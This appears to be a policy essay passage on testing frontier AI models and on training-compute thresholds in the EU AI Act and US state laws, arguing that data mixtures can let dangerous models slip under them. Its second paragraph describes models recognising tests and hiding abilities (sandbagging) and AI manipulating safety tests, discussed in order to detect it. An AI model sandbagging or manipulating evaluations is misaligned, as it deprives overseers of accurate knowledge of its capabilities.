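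Limited internal use can reveal failures that pre-deployment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened when employees used a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited use. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require recurring tests, incident reports and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

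Models may also recognise a test and hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Testing more often would not solve this, since a model that hides an ability in one test can hide it in the next. A forecast made from smaller models could help, because a score far below the forecast would give testers a reason to suspect sandbagging. Nobody has tried this for a dangerous capability, and the forecast would have to be accurate enough to distinguish a hidden ability from one the model has not yet developed.

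## What do the theories imply for compute thresholds in law?

Company testing policies bind only the companies that adopt them. Lawmakers want a rule that identifies, before any testing, which models need attention, and most have chosen one based on training compute. If the data theories are right, a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, because two models trained with the same compute can learn quite different things.

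### The thresholds

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times what Chinchilla used. The developer then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that the model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Unless the model is exempted, the developer must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

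Three US states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a frontier model in almost the same words. All three count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

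| Law | Threshold | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Since January 2026 | A transparency report with each new model and incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
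| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | From January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

None of the four laws forbids training a model above its threshold.

The EU threshold may change. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed to raise it and that experts including Yoshua Bengio support a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the year's priorities. But two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming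 test* (2026), and the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

### A threshold that depended on the data

President Biden's 2023 executive order set two compute thresholds. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, companies had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both figures were interim until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out. The next administration revoked the order, and AGORA's *Executive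 Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct.

The clause contains no reason for the factor of a thousand. By a rough calculation using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²³ FLOP uses about 580 billion tokens and one of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 18 trillion. If biology made up about 3% of its data, a general model at the higher threshold would therefore train on as much biology as a purely biological model at the lower one.

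The same calculation exposes a gap. A model at 10²⁵ FLOP with a tenth of its data from biology would also see about 580 billion biological tokens, yet neither threshold would cover it. (The comparison is loose, since models that read DNA or protein sequences learn different things from models that read articles about them.)

### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the standard case for using compute: it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve further scrutiny.

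The biggest advantage of compute thresholds is probably that they can give a warning before pretraining starts, which no test of capabilities could do. Developers have to reserve computing power well before a large run, so they know roughly how much it will use. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit those resources, before pretraining begins.

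Scaling laws support part of the case for compute thresholds. For a fixed training recipe, compute predicts average loss extremely well, as the Delphi forecast showed. Compute is a reasonable guide for a regulator who wants to know which models are likely to be strong overall.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more guarded, concluding that training compute should not be the only test and works best, if used at all, as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. It notes that efficiency gains may require frequent updates to any threshold, that image and language models use very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model.

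Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

### What a different data mixture could do

Part of that uncertainty comes from the data. In both the biography experiments and *Deep Ignorance*, models of the same size differed sharply in what they knew because their training text differed. A compute threshold would not distinguish between such models.

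The quanta theory's arrival formula gives a sense of how large the effect could be. If parameters grow in proportion to data, making a skill k times more common divides the compute at which it arrives by k², or by about k^1.74 under Gu and colleagues' measured law for facts. The table shows both estimates for a skill that would arrive at 10²⁶ FLOP with an ordinary data mixture.

| Change in the mixture | Arrival by the quanta formula | Arrival by Gu and colleagues' law |
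|---|---|---|
| Skill 3 times as common | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Skill 10 times as common | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Skill 30 times as common | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

With threefold enrichment of the training data, the skill would appear at a level of compute well below the state thresholds. With tenfold enrichment, it would also appear below the EU threshold, at about a hundredth of the compute needed with the ordinary mixture.

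That factor of a hundred is very uncertain. The largest models in Gu and colleagues' comparison of sizes used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold, and nobody has tested either formula near that threshold. The calculation also assumes that a tenfold increase in text from a domain makes the dangerous skill ten times as common, but ten times as many chemistry papers might contain hardly any more of the information that matters for a weapon. Some fields also don't have ten times as much text to add, although repeating or condensing existing text did help models memorise facts.

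Prerequisites also limit the shift. Raising one domain from 5% to 50% of the mixture cuts everything else from 95% to 50%, so by the same formula the other skills need 3.6 times as much compute. If exploiting software flaws depends on general programming ability, extra hacking text cannot teach it to a model that is still too small to program well. A hundredfold shift is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess for skills like this, though it may be roughly right for isolated facts.

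Compute thresholds remain unreliable even if the rival theory is right and network design fixes the exponents. The data still changes the coefficients, and doubling a coefficient multiplies the compute needed for the same performance by 64. Under all of the theories, the data could move the compute a capability requires across the gap between the EU and state thresholds.

How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on how steeply the capability rises with compute. Suppose models succeed at a dangerous task half the time at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes a hundredfold increase in compute, a model at 10²⁵ already succeeds 10% of the time, and no threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones. If the rise takes only a doubling, a model at 5 × 10²⁵ succeeds about 1% of the time, so a threshold there would separate them neatly. But a tenfold enrichment of the data would then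 move the whole rise below that threshold. A threshold works best for a sudden gain at a known scale, and nobody can yet predict that scale for a dangerous capability.

### Should the thresholds be lower?

To allow for a tenfold enrichment, the states would have to lower their thresholds to between 1 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU would have to lower its threshold to roughly 10²³ FLOP, the level at which a model that generates language starts to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10²⁴ the most cautious option but warns of unnecessary burdens.

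Those burdens would be considerable, because fixed thresholds already catch more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. This growth is the main reason to raise the EU threshold. Raising it would spare regulators from overseeing many ordinary models, but it would also let a model with an unusual data mixture use more compute without crossing the threshold. Lowering the threshold only for certain kinds of data, as the 2023 order did, at least targets the right models.

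### Cheaper answers and later training

Compute used after pretraining creates a second gap. The state laws count reinforcement learning, but this seldom changes whether a model crosses the threshold, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve capabilities while adding little compute. A model pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if its ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute were nine times that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

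Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. This partly changes the training data, because the developer can use the large model to generate as many examples of a rare skill as they want. EU guidelines count the original model's compute towards that of the distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended definition of a frontier model has no such clause.

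No threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough of this compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase. If a threshold included this compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know when training ends.

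Falling prices widen the gap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that buys 100 attempts at a task today would buy 10,000 in under two years. Because the estimate covers the cost of using models, not training them, lowering training thresholds 13-fold a year to match would be a mistake.

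*Beyond Training* (2026) uses this to argue for keeping compute thresholds as a first screen and writing separate rules for what happens after training. That seems the right reading of the dispute between Hooker and the defenders of thresholds. Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, and weaker against one that uses the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. Even then, a threshold that misses dangerous models is a problem if nobody checks them later.

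### What else could trigger a law?

**Thresholds by domain** are the alternative that follows most directly from the theories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly in general, and suggests separate thresholds for different "risk verticals". The word "primarily" in the 2023 order shows how easily a definition can leave something out, and counting the tokens from a domain would be better than asking whether they make up most of the data. But Gu and colleagues got a model to learn more facts by rewriting some of the text in a shorter form, so a developer could stay below a token limit and still teach a model more.

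Regulators could instead ask developers what is in the data. The EU already requires a public summary of training content, and a California law makes developers post documentation of their training data, according to a digest of SB 53 on CalMatters. The share of data on each topic would still be a crude guide to how often a skill helps with prediction. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that data is a far less reliable proxy than compute because quality matters more than volume. A detailed public breakdown might also show others how to build a dangerous model. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid that, and if they came with test results, they would give researchers the evidence to check the theories on large models.

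A capability trigger would avoid proxies. The EU's law formally has one, since exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the quality or size of the model's data set. The EU can therefore act on a small model trained on a dangerous mixture, which the three state laws do not allow, but someone has to notice the model first. Capability tests also come late, and there is little agreement on what score should count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their own capability thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

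Revenue is easy to check and keeps the heaviest duties off small companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that New York replaced its compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. But revenue is unrelated to what a model has learned. California's legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

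It will be hard to move away from compute thresholds under the criteria for California's coming review. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A rule based on training data could meet the first criterion, because developers plan their data mixtures in advance. But it would be hard to apply and verify until regulators can inspect the data and researchers can say which parts of it matter.
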